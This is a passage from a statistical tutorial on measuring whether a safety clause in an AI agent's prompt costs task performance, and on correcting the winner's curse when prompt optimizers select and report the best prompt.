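The security clause would lower the score by 5.4 points if an optimizer scored only function, but raise it slightly if the optimizer required both function and security. The comparison doesn't isolate the clause's effect, however, because only the first prompt explicitly asked the agent to verify its code. That difference could explain some of the lost functionality.

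Agents can also score very well on functional tests while writing insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 coding tasks that never mentioned security. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but none produced code that was both functional and secure on more than 25.1%.

### Prompt-wording noise

Bonagiri and colleagues also tried a milder sentence that only allowed the agent to quit. Llama 3.3 70B never quit under this prompt, yet its helpfulness score rose by 0.11, several times the average drop with the stricter clause. Quitting can't explain the rise, so it must have come from random variation or from the presence of extra text.

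Prompt-wording noise is how much scores vary between prompts that mean the same thing. In the OPRO experiments, two phrases about solving a problem step by step led to GSM8K scores 22 points apart. Qi and colleagues' rewording changed no requirement but broke 2% to 7% of the mathematics solutions.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied this noise on a larger scale. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had one model answer all of them and had another grade the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less between variants for instructions with higher average scores. The fitted average score was about 83 for instructions with a standard deviation of 10 points and about 91 for those with a standard deviation of 2. A ceiling effect may explain part of this pattern, because scores near 100 have little room to vary. Some variants also contained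 typos, vague wording or unrelated background, so the spread is larger than harmless rephrasing alone would produce.

Deleting a clause also rewords the prompt, so a simple comparison with and without the clause mixes the effect of removing the rule with the noise that any rewording introduces.

### A fair test

A fair test starts from one prompt and changes only the clause. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) did this in *Mind the GAP* for agents in six regulated fields, such as finance and law. They kept the base prompt the same within each field and varied only a suffix. The safety suffix told the agent to verify that the action was authorized before calling any tool. They tested each scenario in two wordings and three runs per configuration, included legitimate requests as controls, and corrected for the number of comparisons. To measure how much a clause lowers task performance, a developer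 would also need several wordings of the base prompt and a placebo.

The placebo is a harmless passage, about as long as the safety clause, that the developer deletes for comparison. If deleting it raises the score just as much, the gain has nothing to do with safety. Placebos have overturned plausible explanations in other studies. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models were less accurate when they read proposed solutions before answering than when they solved the problem afresh. Solutions to unrelated problems, of similar total length, caused much of the same loss, and the difference between relevant and unrelated solutions was not distinguishable from zero. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which tested prompts for helping small models repair their code, a placebo without the useful content led to 12 successes and the real prompt to 10.

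The opposite result is also possible. *PsyAgent* (2026) compared prompts of about 514 tokens with and without the matching personality profile, and concluded that a shorter prompt alone could not explain the effect of removing the profile. But the replacement text came from a different profile and may have contradicted the rest of the prompt. Placebo text can itself do harm. In the test with unrelated solutions, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

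A placebo should therefore be dull, consistent with the rest of the prompt, and free of anything the model could mistake for an answer. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a general reminder to read carefully and follow the required format. That wouldn't suit the shop, because it might improve the replies.

The refund clause has ten words. The developer could add two other ten-word sentences to the prompt and then delete one of the three at a time:

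| Deleted sentence | A gain from this deletion would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Never issue a refund without approval from a human supervisor." | A cost of the clause, of any extra rule or of any extra text |
| "The shop opened its first store in a converted bakery." | A cost of any extra text |
| "Never answer a customer in Latin without a specific request." | A cost of any extra rule or of any extra text |

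The three shortened prompts are equally long, so the developer can compare them directly. If the prompt without the refund clause does better than the other two, the clause itself lowers performance. If it does no better than the prompt without the rule about Latin, the problem is the number of rules, and the shop can cut one it doesn't need and keep the refund clause. Testing only one sentence of each kind could give a misleading result by chance, so a careful developer would try several.

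The developer should run every version on the same requests and score the versions in pairs on each one. The requests should include harmless questions close to the clause's subject, since false refusals are most likely there. Recording unapproved refunds separately also helps, because the developer can then compare the clause's benefit with any loss in task performance.

### How many requests the test needs

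Let $q$ again be the share of discordant items, and let $\Delta$ be the clause cost. For an 80% chance of detecting the cost at the usual 5% significance level, the number of requests is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, q}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, q}{\Delta^2}.$$

| Discordant items | Cost of 1 point | Cost of 2 points | Cost of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 157 |
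| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 314 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 628 |

Without pairing, detecting a 2-point drop at around 70% accuracy would take about 8,200 requests for each prompt, instead of 1,960 requests shared by both.

The shop's 50 requests are too few to show whether the clause lowers performance. If 10% of requests are discordant, the clause can lower the success rate by at most 10 points, which happens when every discordant request succeeds only without the clause. Even then, an exact test needs at least six such requests to reach significance, and a sample of 50 contains that many only 38% of the time.

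Published tests can be just as small. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared code written with and without added security requirements on 28 tasks, and counted code as a success if it worked and withstood the attacks. The code succeeded on 18 tasks with the requirements and 17 without. Six tasks were successes only with the requirements and five only without them (p = 1.0). The 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from roughly −20 to +27 points, so the requirements could have lowered the rate substantially, raised it substantially or had no effect.

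Running each request several times reduces the noise from varying answers, but it is a poor substitute for more requests. Suppose two runs of an identical prompt would differ on 6% of requests, which leaves 4 of the 10 percentage points for lasting differences between the prompts. With five runs per request, the variance per request falls from 0.10 to $0.04 + 0.06/5 = 0.052$. Detecting a 2-point drop in performance then takes about 1,020 requests instead of 1,960, but 5,100 runs of each prompt instead of 1,960. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile only when new requests are harder to get than computing time.

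Testing on requests where the clause is likely to matter reduces the required sample even more. If 10% of the shop's requests concern refunds and the entire 2-point drop comes from them, the clause lowers the success rate on those requests by 20 points. Even if adding the clause changes whether the model succeeds on 30% of them, about 60 refund requests are enough to detect the effect. This test misses any interference with the other 90%, so the developer still needs to check a sample of ordinary requests for larger losses.

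More requests can't correct for an unusual base wording. Suppose the clause's true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points. With $W$ wordings and $N$ paired comparisons in total, each on a different request, the standard error of the average clause cost is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{W} + \frac{q}{N}}.$$

The first term alone leaves a standard error of 3 points with one wording and about 1 point with ten, no matter how many requests the developer collects. With ten wordings, the developer can detect a 5-point drop in performance from about 440 comparisons, or 44 requests per wording. Detecting a 2-point drop requires a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is impossible with ten wordings. With 36 wordings, it would take about 3,850 comparisons. These figures are slightly optimistic for small numbers of wordings, because the developer also has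 to estimate $\tau$ from the data.

A developer who intends to keep one fixed prompt only needs to measure the safety clause's effect in that prompt. But an optimizer rewrites the prompt repeatedly, so a drop in performance measured in the first version may be smaller, larger or gone by the last.

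## Estimating the true gain after selection

Fifty requests are too few to measure a 2-point drop caused by a clause, but about 50 new requests are enough to check whether a reported 15-point gain is mostly luck. A developer can estimate the true gain more accurately by rescoring the prompts on requests the optimizer never used, or by correcting the winning prompt's score for how the optimizer selected that prompt.

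### Scoring both prompts on new items

The first method runs the starting prompt and the winner on the same held-out items. The winner's luck doesn't carry over to these items, so the new difference between the two prompts is right on average. Both prompts need new scores, because rescoring only the winner would leave any error in the starting score in place. In the GEPA runs on TREC, an unlucky starting score caused more than a quarter of the overstatement.

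Hu and Tang tested this kind of audit on 151 runs that used 16 selection items. They took the incumbent after 19 rounds, treated its gain on 300 held-out items as the true gain, and compared several estimates with it, including audits on items from a separate held-out group. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random scatter.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error (points) | Typical error (points) |
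|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same scores after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 32 items | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit removed the average bias using a tenth as many evaluations as the 1,280 a loop uses to score candidates. But its typical error was 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Some of that error comes from measuring the true gain on 300 items. Subtracting that part leaves an audit error of roughly 5 points.

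At the disagreement rates implied by the table, reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 420 items. The shop's prompts differ on 10% of requests, so it would need 250 items for the same standard error.

A small audit can also be less accurate than the estimate it replaces. In runs with 256 selection items, the loop's own estimate was 1.8 points too high on average, with a typical error of 4.7 points. A 64-item audit of the same runs had no bias, but its typical error was 6.7 points.

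Suppose the shop's optimizer reports a gain of 15 points for a prompt without the refund clause. If the developer compares this prompt with the original on 64 new requests, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to tell a 15-point gain from no gain. If the reported gain is only 4 points, the same test can't reliably tell it from luck. To measure the effect of the clause itself, the developer also has to score the winning prompt with the clause put back, for a total of 192 evaluations across the three prompts. The difference between the winning prompt with and without the clause also has a standard error of about 4 points.

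The audit is unbiased only if the developer reports the result whatever it is. If the developer reports only gains, the bias from the acceptance filter returns, and the reported gains for a neutral edit would average about 3 points.

Testing on new items also leaves some errors uncorrected. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines cases where analysts can't observe the outcome of a new decision and use a statistical model to predict it, such as assigning refugees to cities to raise employment. Of 55 papers in a management journal that reported improvements from such decisions, 53 evaluated them with predicted outcomes. In the paper's simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one, but the usual evaluation still showed gains of around 60%.

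Splitting the data did not solve this problem. Two models fitted to separate halves can make the same systematic errors, and the optimizer favours decisions that those errors make look good. A prompt optimizer is in a better position because it can run every prompt and observe the result, but it faces a similar problem when another language model plays the customer or judges the replies. If the judge counts an unapproved refund as a resolved request, deleting the refund clause will look as good on 10,000 new requests as it did on 50.

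### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set stays fresh only while its results don't influence which prompt the developer keeps. Suppose the shop sets aside 200 requests, reruns its optimizer every week and keeps the final prompt that scores best on them. The 200 requests are then a selection set, and if the final prompts are all equally good, the best score will overstate the gain by an average of 1.6 points after four runs and 3 points after 20.

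This can happen without automatic selection. A developer who reads the failures on the held-out requests and adds a sentence to fix them is fitting the prompt to those requests. The developer could also delete the refund clause by hand if prompts without it score one point higher in three weekly reports, which may look like repeated confirmation. But the reports all use the same 200 requests, and two borderline requests are enough to produce a one-point lead every time.

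Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in 2015, which limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for it, Thresholdout. It needs a training set, a held-out set, a threshold, a noise level and a budget. For the shop, the selection set would take the place of the training set. Each time the developer asks for a prompt's score, Thresholdout does the following:

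1. It computes the score on both sets and compares the difference with the threshold, after adding some random noise.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the score from the selection set. The developer learns almost nothing about the held-out items beyond the fact that they agree.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

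The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. Thresholdout treats the held-out set as the private database.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, also from 2015, for machine learning competitions where entrants submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so an entrant can't benefit from many tiny, lucky improvements. A later revision of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) traces the Ladder's guarantee to the short description length of its transcript, the record of its answers. A short transcript can't contain enough information about the hidden items for entrants to fit them closely.

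Neither method would help the shop much with sets of 50 requests. Even without selection, a prompt's measured gain would typically differ by about 6 points between two such sets. Thresholdout's threshold would have to be higher than 6 points, or chance differences would soon use up its budget. A prompt with a false gain of 4 points would then pass as consistent, and Thresholdout would return the inflated selection score. The Ladder has the same weakness, since a margin wide enough to exclude luck would also hide most real improvements.

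Simpler measures suit a small team better. The shop receives new requests every day, so it can refresh the held-out set after each use. The main work is deciding what counts as resolving each request. If new requests are scarce, the developer can limit reuse of the held-out set by deciding in advance when to score the optimizer's output on it, ideally only once, on the final prompt. Someone with a single pool of 200 requests can split it before the run, for instance into 136 for selection and 64 for the audit, though the smaller selection set makes the choice of prompt a little worse.

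### Shrinking the winner's lead

The second way to estimate the winner's true gain needs no new items. The developer multiplies the winner's measured lead over the average candidate in its round by $h_w^2 = s^2/(s^2 + e_\eta^2)$, the fraction of that lead that is real on average. As before, $s$ is the spread of the candidates' true gains and $e_\eta$ is the candidate-specific noise.

Suppose the shop's 20 rewrites have a true spread of 1 point and candidate noise of 3.16 points, and the winner leads by 6 points. The fraction of that lead expected to be real is $1/(1+10)$, or 9%, so the estimated true lead is about 0.5 points.

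A rewrite can beat the other rewrites and still be worse than the incumbent. If rewrites lower performance by 2 points on average, a winner that is truly 0.5 points better than the average rewrite is expected to be 1.5 points worse than the prompt it replaces. The developer therefore needs to know how rewrites do on average. The round's own scores are a poor guide to this because every gain is measured against the same incumbent score, so any luck in that score shifts them all. In this example, the formula that Hu and Tang derive for the gain over the incumbent gives the round's average measured gain a weight of only 0.5%. The estimate of the average depends almost entirely on what the developer already knew, for example from a pilot run with many held-out items.

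The true spread is hard to estimate as well. The developer can subtract the expected noise from the measured spread in the optimizer's log. But with 20 rewrites and a true spread of 1 point, the measured spread would be below the expected noise in about four rounds out of ten, and the estimate would then be zero.

Shrinkage works well when averaged over many rounds and runs. When Hu and Tang applied it to winners chosen on 16 items, the average estimated lead was within 0.6 points of the held-out average, compared with an error of 5.0 points without shrinkage. For the total gain of a complete run, it reduced the average error from 10.8 points to 0.7. That average combines errors in both directions, from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task. On TREC, where the first rewrites produced large real gains, shrinkage lowered the estimate too much. On Banking77 and GSM8K it lowered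 the estimate too little, because it can't correct for the luck that an incumbent has accumulated on reused items. The typical error was 10.7 points, the same as for an audit on only 16 new items.

For the refund clause, shrinkage reduces the rewrite's measured lead of 6 points to an estimated gain of half a point, which removes most of the apparent case for deletion. That estimate is for the whole rewrite and doesn't separate the deletion from the other edits. If 8 of the 20 rewrites lack the clause, the developer can compare their average score with that of the other 12. The winner's curse doesn't affect this comparison, because the prompts are grouped by their text, not their scores. But the standard error of the difference is at least 1.5 points, and any other edits that tend to accompany the deletion would distort the result.

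### Inference on winners

Shrinkage requires an assumption about how good candidates usually are. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, avoid that assumption by using the fact that the winner won. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024, deals with cases such as choosing the best of several treatments in a trial. In the simplest version, the scores have independent errors of equal size, and the calculation takes four steps:

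1. Note the winner's score and the runner-up's score.
2. The developer is looking at this prompt only because it beat the runner-up. If it had scored lower, another prompt would have won. Its possible scores, given that it won, therefore follow a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off.
3. Find the true accuracy for which the observed score would be the median of that truncated curve. This is the corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.
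4. Find the two accuracies for which the observed score would lie at the 2.5% and 97.5% points. They form a 95% confidence interval.

The size of the correction depends on how close the race was. Suppose the shop's winner scores 82% and each score has a standard deviation of 6.5 points:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 4% to 93% | 69% to 95% |
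| 70% | 82% | 66% to 95% | 69% to 95% |

The correction leaves a clear winner's score unchanged. After a close race, it lowers the estimate by 13 points and makes the interval so wide that it is nearly useless. The correction is still appropriate in a close race, because in the earlier example with 20 independent scores, the expected winning score was 82% even though every prompt's true accuracy was 70%.

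Real rewrites have correlated errors, so the general method computes the cut-off from the full covariance matrix of the scores. With the correlation of 0.76 from the earlier example, the cut-off in the close race would fall from 80% to about 74%, and the corrected estimate would be 81%. The correction is smaller because luck that all the prompts share doesn't affect which one wins. If the requests were easy, the estimate will still be too high, so the developer should apply the method to the gain over the incumbent.

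These intervals are valid conditional on which prompt won. If the shop repeated the whole experiment many times, the interval would contain the true accuracy in 95% of the runs in which this prompt came first. A developer who only needs intervals to be right in 95% of all searches, whichever prompt wins, can use a projection interval. To compute it, the developer makes a band wide enough to contain the true accuracies of all 20 prompts at once, then takes the winner's part of the band, which here is 82% plus or minus about 20 points.

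Andrews and colleagues also combine the conditional and projection methods in a hybrid interval. It applies the conditional calculation inside a slightly wider projection interval, so it can't become as extreme as the conditional interval in the table. In all their simulated cases with 10 or 50 options, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the projection interval.

In an experiment on charitable giving that offered donors various matching schemes, the corrected estimates for the best scheme were below the entire conventional confidence interval. In a second application, which selected neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility, a common form of shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. This shrinkage removes the winner's curse only when true effects follow a normal distribution, as it assumes.

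Inference on winners needs a finite set of options, approximately normal scores, a good estimate of their covariances and a known selection rule. The basic theory also assumes that the options were fixed before anyone saw the scores. MIPROv2 comes fairly close to meeting this condition when it writes its instructions in advance, but GEPA does not meet it, because the scores determine which prompts it revises. Scores on 50 requests move in steps of 2 points and often tie, so a normal curve fits them only roughly.

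The method can estimate a different measure from the one used for selection, which is useful for the refund clause. An optimizer might choose a prompt by its score on all requests, while the developer wants to know how it performs on refund requests alone. The correction accounts for any random error common to both scores. But with only five refund requests among the 50, a normal approximation would be poor.

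Andrews and colleagues point out that splitting the data also solves the problem, but the choice is then based on less data, and the estimate leaves out the data used for choosing. They derive split-sample estimates that recover some of the discarded information.

### Six ways to report the best prompt

Cross-fitting reduces this waste by using every item for both selection and scoring. The developer divides the items into two halves, picks the best prompt on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results. No prompt is scored on items that were used to choose it. But the two halves may pick different prompts, so the average estimates how well a prompt chosen with half the data usually performs. It may not be accurate for the final winner or any other single prompt.

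Cross-fitting also requires splitting the items before the optimizer uses them. If GEPA developed a prompt over many rounds using all 50 requests, both halves have already influenced the prompt, and splitting them afterwards can't undo that.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, the August 2026 study of text classification prompts, compared six ways to report the winner of such a search:

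- the raw score, without correction;
- a single split, with one part for choosing and the other for reporting;
- a correction based on the total number of candidates;
- a correction based on the effective number of candidates;
- cross-fitting;
- a bootstrap, which redraws items from the recorded ones many times and repeats the choice to estimate the bias.

The study judged the methods by bias, mean squared error and how often their 90% intervals contained the true value. The correction based on the effective number did better than the one based on the total number on all three measures, and its mean squared error was at least as low as that of every other method. The correction based on the total number overshot so far that it was worse than the raw score.

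The shop's example shows how that can happen. Its 20 similar rewrites all have a true score of 70%, and the winner's expected score is about 76%. A standard bound for 20 independent candidates is $\sqrt{2 \ln 20}$ times the standard deviation of 6.5 points, or about 16 points. Subtracting this from 76% gives 60%, which is 10 points too low, whereas the raw score is only 6 points too high.

To estimate the effective number, the developer needs a record of which items each candidate got right. The estimate is imprecise when the test set is small. Even the method with the lowest squared error of the six methods can leave some bias.

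The study also resampled the record to predict the bias of a live run of EvoPromptGA, an optimizer that breeds prompts with a genetic algorithm. The measured bias was within the predicted 90% range on all three tasks. A developer could therefore run a pool of prompts once on many items and use the results to simulate searches of different sizes without running the prompts again. The study also used such simulations to decide how to divide a fixed budget between prompts and items. It was best to spend almost the whole budget on items when accuracy was already near its ceiling, but testing more prompts continued to help when there was room to improve.

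All the corrections in the comparison apply to the winner's score. If the shop subtracts 6 points from its new prompt's score but doesn't correct the score of an incumbent that won its own round by luck, the comparison will be unfair to the new prompt. That could protect a refund clause in the incumbent, or block a rewrite that restores the clause if the incumbent lacks it.

### SIREN and the tuning procedure

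A score can describe a single prompt or the tuning procedure that produced it. The shop can use the first kind of estimate to predict how its chosen prompt will do next month. A shop that reoptimizes every week needs the second kind, which is the average performance to expect from running the optimizer again on a new sample of requests and deploying the result.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, aim at the second question with SIREN, a reporting method first posted in May 2026 and revised in November. It starts after the optimizer has finished:

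1. The developer freezes a shortlist of the prompts that the optimizer retained and takes a separate pool of items that it never used.
2. Every prompt on the shortlist runs on every item in the pool.
3. SIREN splits the pool at random into two halves. Scores on the first half determine a weight for each prompt, with higher weights for better scores. SIREN then computes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
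4. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.
5. To get a confidence interval, it changes the weight of each item at random 2,000 times and measures how much the estimate moves. The optimizer doesn't have to run again.

The weights vary smoothly because small score differences would otherwise switch the whole choice from one prompt to another, making confidence intervals unreliable when prompts nearly tie. In a simulation with near-ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when SIREN picked a single winner in each split, compared with at least 93.7% with smooth weights.

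Another simulation isolates the winner's curse by comparing 50 equally good prompts on 500 items. The best raw score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They ran 176 combinations of the two subjects, 11 open-weight models, two prompt search methods and four budgets. The next table gives the average absolute error of each reporting method in percentage points, first against SIREN's target and then against a target that matches how the method chooses a prompt. The last column shows how often the method, judged by its own target, was correct about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

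| Reporting method | Error against SIREN's target | Error against own target | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| One split | 1.67 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| Ten splits, best prompt in each | 1.30 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

SIREN looks far better than the raw best score in the first column of figures, but no better in the other two. The weights explain most of the difference. At the setting used in these experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%. SIREN's target is close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts, so the best prompt's lead over that average counts as error even when it is real. For law questions with random search, the best raw score gave the same result as SIREN's target on whether tuning had helped in only 15 of 44 combinations.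 The other 29 results were not necessarily false gains for a developer who deploys only the best prompt.

The second column of figures doesn't show that the raw score is reliable either. Its targets are calculated as if the recorded scores on the pool were the true scores, so they can't reveal any luck already in those scores.

Some smaller tests used items that played no part in the estimate. In nested cross-validation on the law questions, which reruns the whole search for each part of the data, SIREN's estimate was 0.66 points above the score of the same weighted rule on the outer test items. In another experiment, SIREN estimated 35.0% from one run, and the prompts the optimizer returned over ten runs averaged 35.2%. These two figures are too uncertain to show that they agree to within a point. SIREN's guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, so it doesn't include variation between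 optimizer runs.

For the shop, a SIREN estimate could combine five prompts that contain the refund clause with five that lack it, so it wouldn't show whether the clause matters. The underlying record would be more useful because it contains every prompt's result on every item, which lets the developer compare particular prompts.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the data they need and in what their estimates describe.

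| Method | Needs | Estimates | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit on new items | A few hundred unused items for gains of a few points | The gain of one prompt | The result guides further choices, or the judge is biased |
| Reusable holdout or Ladder | A large held-out set and a limit on answers | Scores of many prompts over time | The set is small or the budget runs out |
| Shrinkage | The log, plus the average and spread of true effects | The winner's lead, or its gain if the average effect is known | Items are reused for many rounds, or a few candidates are extreme |
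| Inference on winners | Scores, their covariances and the selection rule | The score or gain of the chosen prompt | Earlier scores shaped the candidates; intervals are very wide after a close race |
| Effective-number correction | Item-by-item results for all candidates | The score of the winner | The effective number is imprecise |
| Cross-fitting | Items that the optimizer has not used | The average result of choosing with part of the data | The optimizer has already used all the items |
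| SIREN | A frozen shortlist and a separate pool | A weighted choice from the shortlist | The developer deploys only the top prompt and the others are much worse |
| Nested cross-validation | Many complete optimizer runs | The whole tuning procedure | Runs are too expensive, or too few |

The audit is the best method for a single decision about the refund clause. It runs the original prompt, the winner, and the winner with the clause restored on the same new requests. With 250 requests, this takes 750 evaluations and gives each comparison a standard error of about 2 points. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations, so it can be used first to check whether the reported gain is large enough to justify the audit.

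A team that runs the optimizer every week also needs to know how often it drops the safety clause, which estimates of task performance don't measure. The developer can rerun the optimizer on several samples of requests and check whether each final prompt still contains the clause. If the clause remains after all ten independent runs, the optimizer could still drop it in as many as 26% of runs, at 95% confidence.

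## Deciding which edits to accept when many are tried

A stricter acceptance rule can reject a bad edit during optimization, before a developer audits the final prompt. Greedy acceptance requires only one extra success on 50 requests to accept an edit, and it applies this standard to every candidate in the run.

### Acceptance as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the candidate prompt is no better than the incumbent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed, if the two prompts are equally good. The optimizer accepts the candidate only if the p-value is no higher than a level $\alpha$ chosen in advance, often 5%.

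For two prompts scored right or wrong on the same items, the usual choice is the test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which uses only the discordant items. Call such an item a win if only the candidate gets it right, and a loss if only the incumbent does. Between equally good prompts, wins and losses are as likely as heads and tails. For $w$ wins among $m$ discordant items, the exact one-sided p-value is therefore

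$$p = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{j=w}^{m}\binom{m}{j}.$$

A candidate with five wins and no losses has a p-value of 1/32, or 3.1%, and passes at the 5% level. A candidate with five wins and one loss has a p-value of 10.9% and fails. Greedy acceptance would accept even a candidate with five wins and four losses, where the p-value is 50%.

McNemar's test is valid only on items where either prompt could do better than the other. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (2025) describes an optimizer that groups the questions a prompt got wrong. It accepts a revised prompt if the revision answers at least half of a group correctly and the McNemar p-value on that group is at most 0.0625. The old prompt failed every question in the group, so the revision can't do worse on any of them. Some of those failures were probably borderline, and almost any rewording would fix a few of them, so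 the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### False acceptances over many tests

A 5% significance level limits the risk of a false acceptance in a single test. If an optimizer independently tests 20 neutral edits, each with a 5% chance of being falsely accepted, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The loops that Hu and Tang studied proposed up to 80 candidates per run.

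Statisticians measure the risk over many tests in two main ways. Let $R$ be the number of edits accepted and $V$ the number of those accepted falsely. The familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

If a run accepts 20 edits and one of them is a false acceptance, it has made a familywise error, even though only 5% of its acceptances are false. The familywise error rate is the better one to control for protecting the refund clause, because a single false acceptance is enough to delete it.

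The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise error rate by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The individual error probabilities then add up to at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated, as they are when all the prompts run on the same requests.

Holm's method also controls the familywise rate but is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with $\alpha/20$, $\alpha/19$, $\alpha/18$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

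The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/20$, then accepts the $k$ candidates with the smallest p-values. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

Suppose the four best of the shop's 20 rewrites have the records below and the other 16 have p-values above 5%.

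| Wins and losses | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 7 and 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |

Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first rewrite, and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the first two. Holm has no advantage over Bonferroni for an optimizer that keeps one winner per round, because both apply the same threshold to the best candidate.

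Researchers on prompt optimization mostly use these corrections to analyse finished experiments. Melcer and colleagues used Bonferroni significance thresholds as low as 0.0125 when they compared training methods. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) ran 60 tests for links between prompt features and performance gains, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction because about three tests would reach the 5% level by chance.

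### Twenty candidates on 50 requests

Under the Bonferroni limit of 0.0025, a rewrite of the shop's prompt needs at least nine wins on discordant requests if it has no losses, and at least twelve if it has one. When the two prompts differ on 10% of requests, a set of 50 has only five discordant requests on average, and nine or more just 6% of the time.

The next table gives the chance that each rule accepts a single candidate on 50 new requests, with 10% of requests discordant.

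| True effect of the edit | Greedy acceptance | McNemar at 5% | McNemar corrected for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 25% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |
| 0 | 41% | 1.2% | below 0.01% |
| +2 points | 59% | 3.6% | 0.05% |
| +5 points | 82% | 13% | 0.4% |
| +10 points | over 99% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the edit fixes one request in ten and breaks none, yet the corrected test would reject the edit 94% of the time. Fifty requests are too few to support a familywise claim about 20 rewrites. To detect a 5-point gain 80% of the time at the corrected level, the shop would need about 530 requests, and for a 2-point gain about 3,300. At OPRO's scale of 1,600 instructions, an edit would need 15 wins and no losses to pass the corrected test.

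The uncorrected McNemar's test at 5% is more useful, but it still rejects 87% of edits worth 5 points. Such an edit is about ten times as likely to pass as a neutral one, compared with twice as likely under greedy acceptance. The 1.2% acceptance rate for neutral edits applies only to a candidate chosen before anyone saw its score. If the optimizer picks the best of 20 neutral rewrites and then tests it on the same requests, the risk of a false acceptance in that round can be as high as 25%.

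### PACE

*PACE*, released in June 2026, replaces the fixed test with a betting score. The score $E$ starts at 1. The optimizer runs both prompts on one item after another, skips the ties, and updates the score after each discordant item:

$$E \leftarrow E \times (1 + \lambda) \text{ after a win}, \qquad E \leftarrow E \times (1 - \lambda) \text{ after a loss}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the fraction of the current score bet on the candidate. Its default is 0.5, so a win multiplies the score by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The optimizer accepts the candidate as soon as the score reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. Seven straight wins bring the score to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate needs at least eight wins. If it loses one item, it needs ten.

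The rule allows early stopping because the game is fair. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected score is at most 1 no matter when the optimizer stops. If the score reached 20 in more than one game out of 20, a player who always stopped at that moment would come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. McNemar's test lacks this guarantee, so a developer who recalculated its p-value after every request and stopped at the first value below 5% would wrongly accept a candidate more than 5% of the time.

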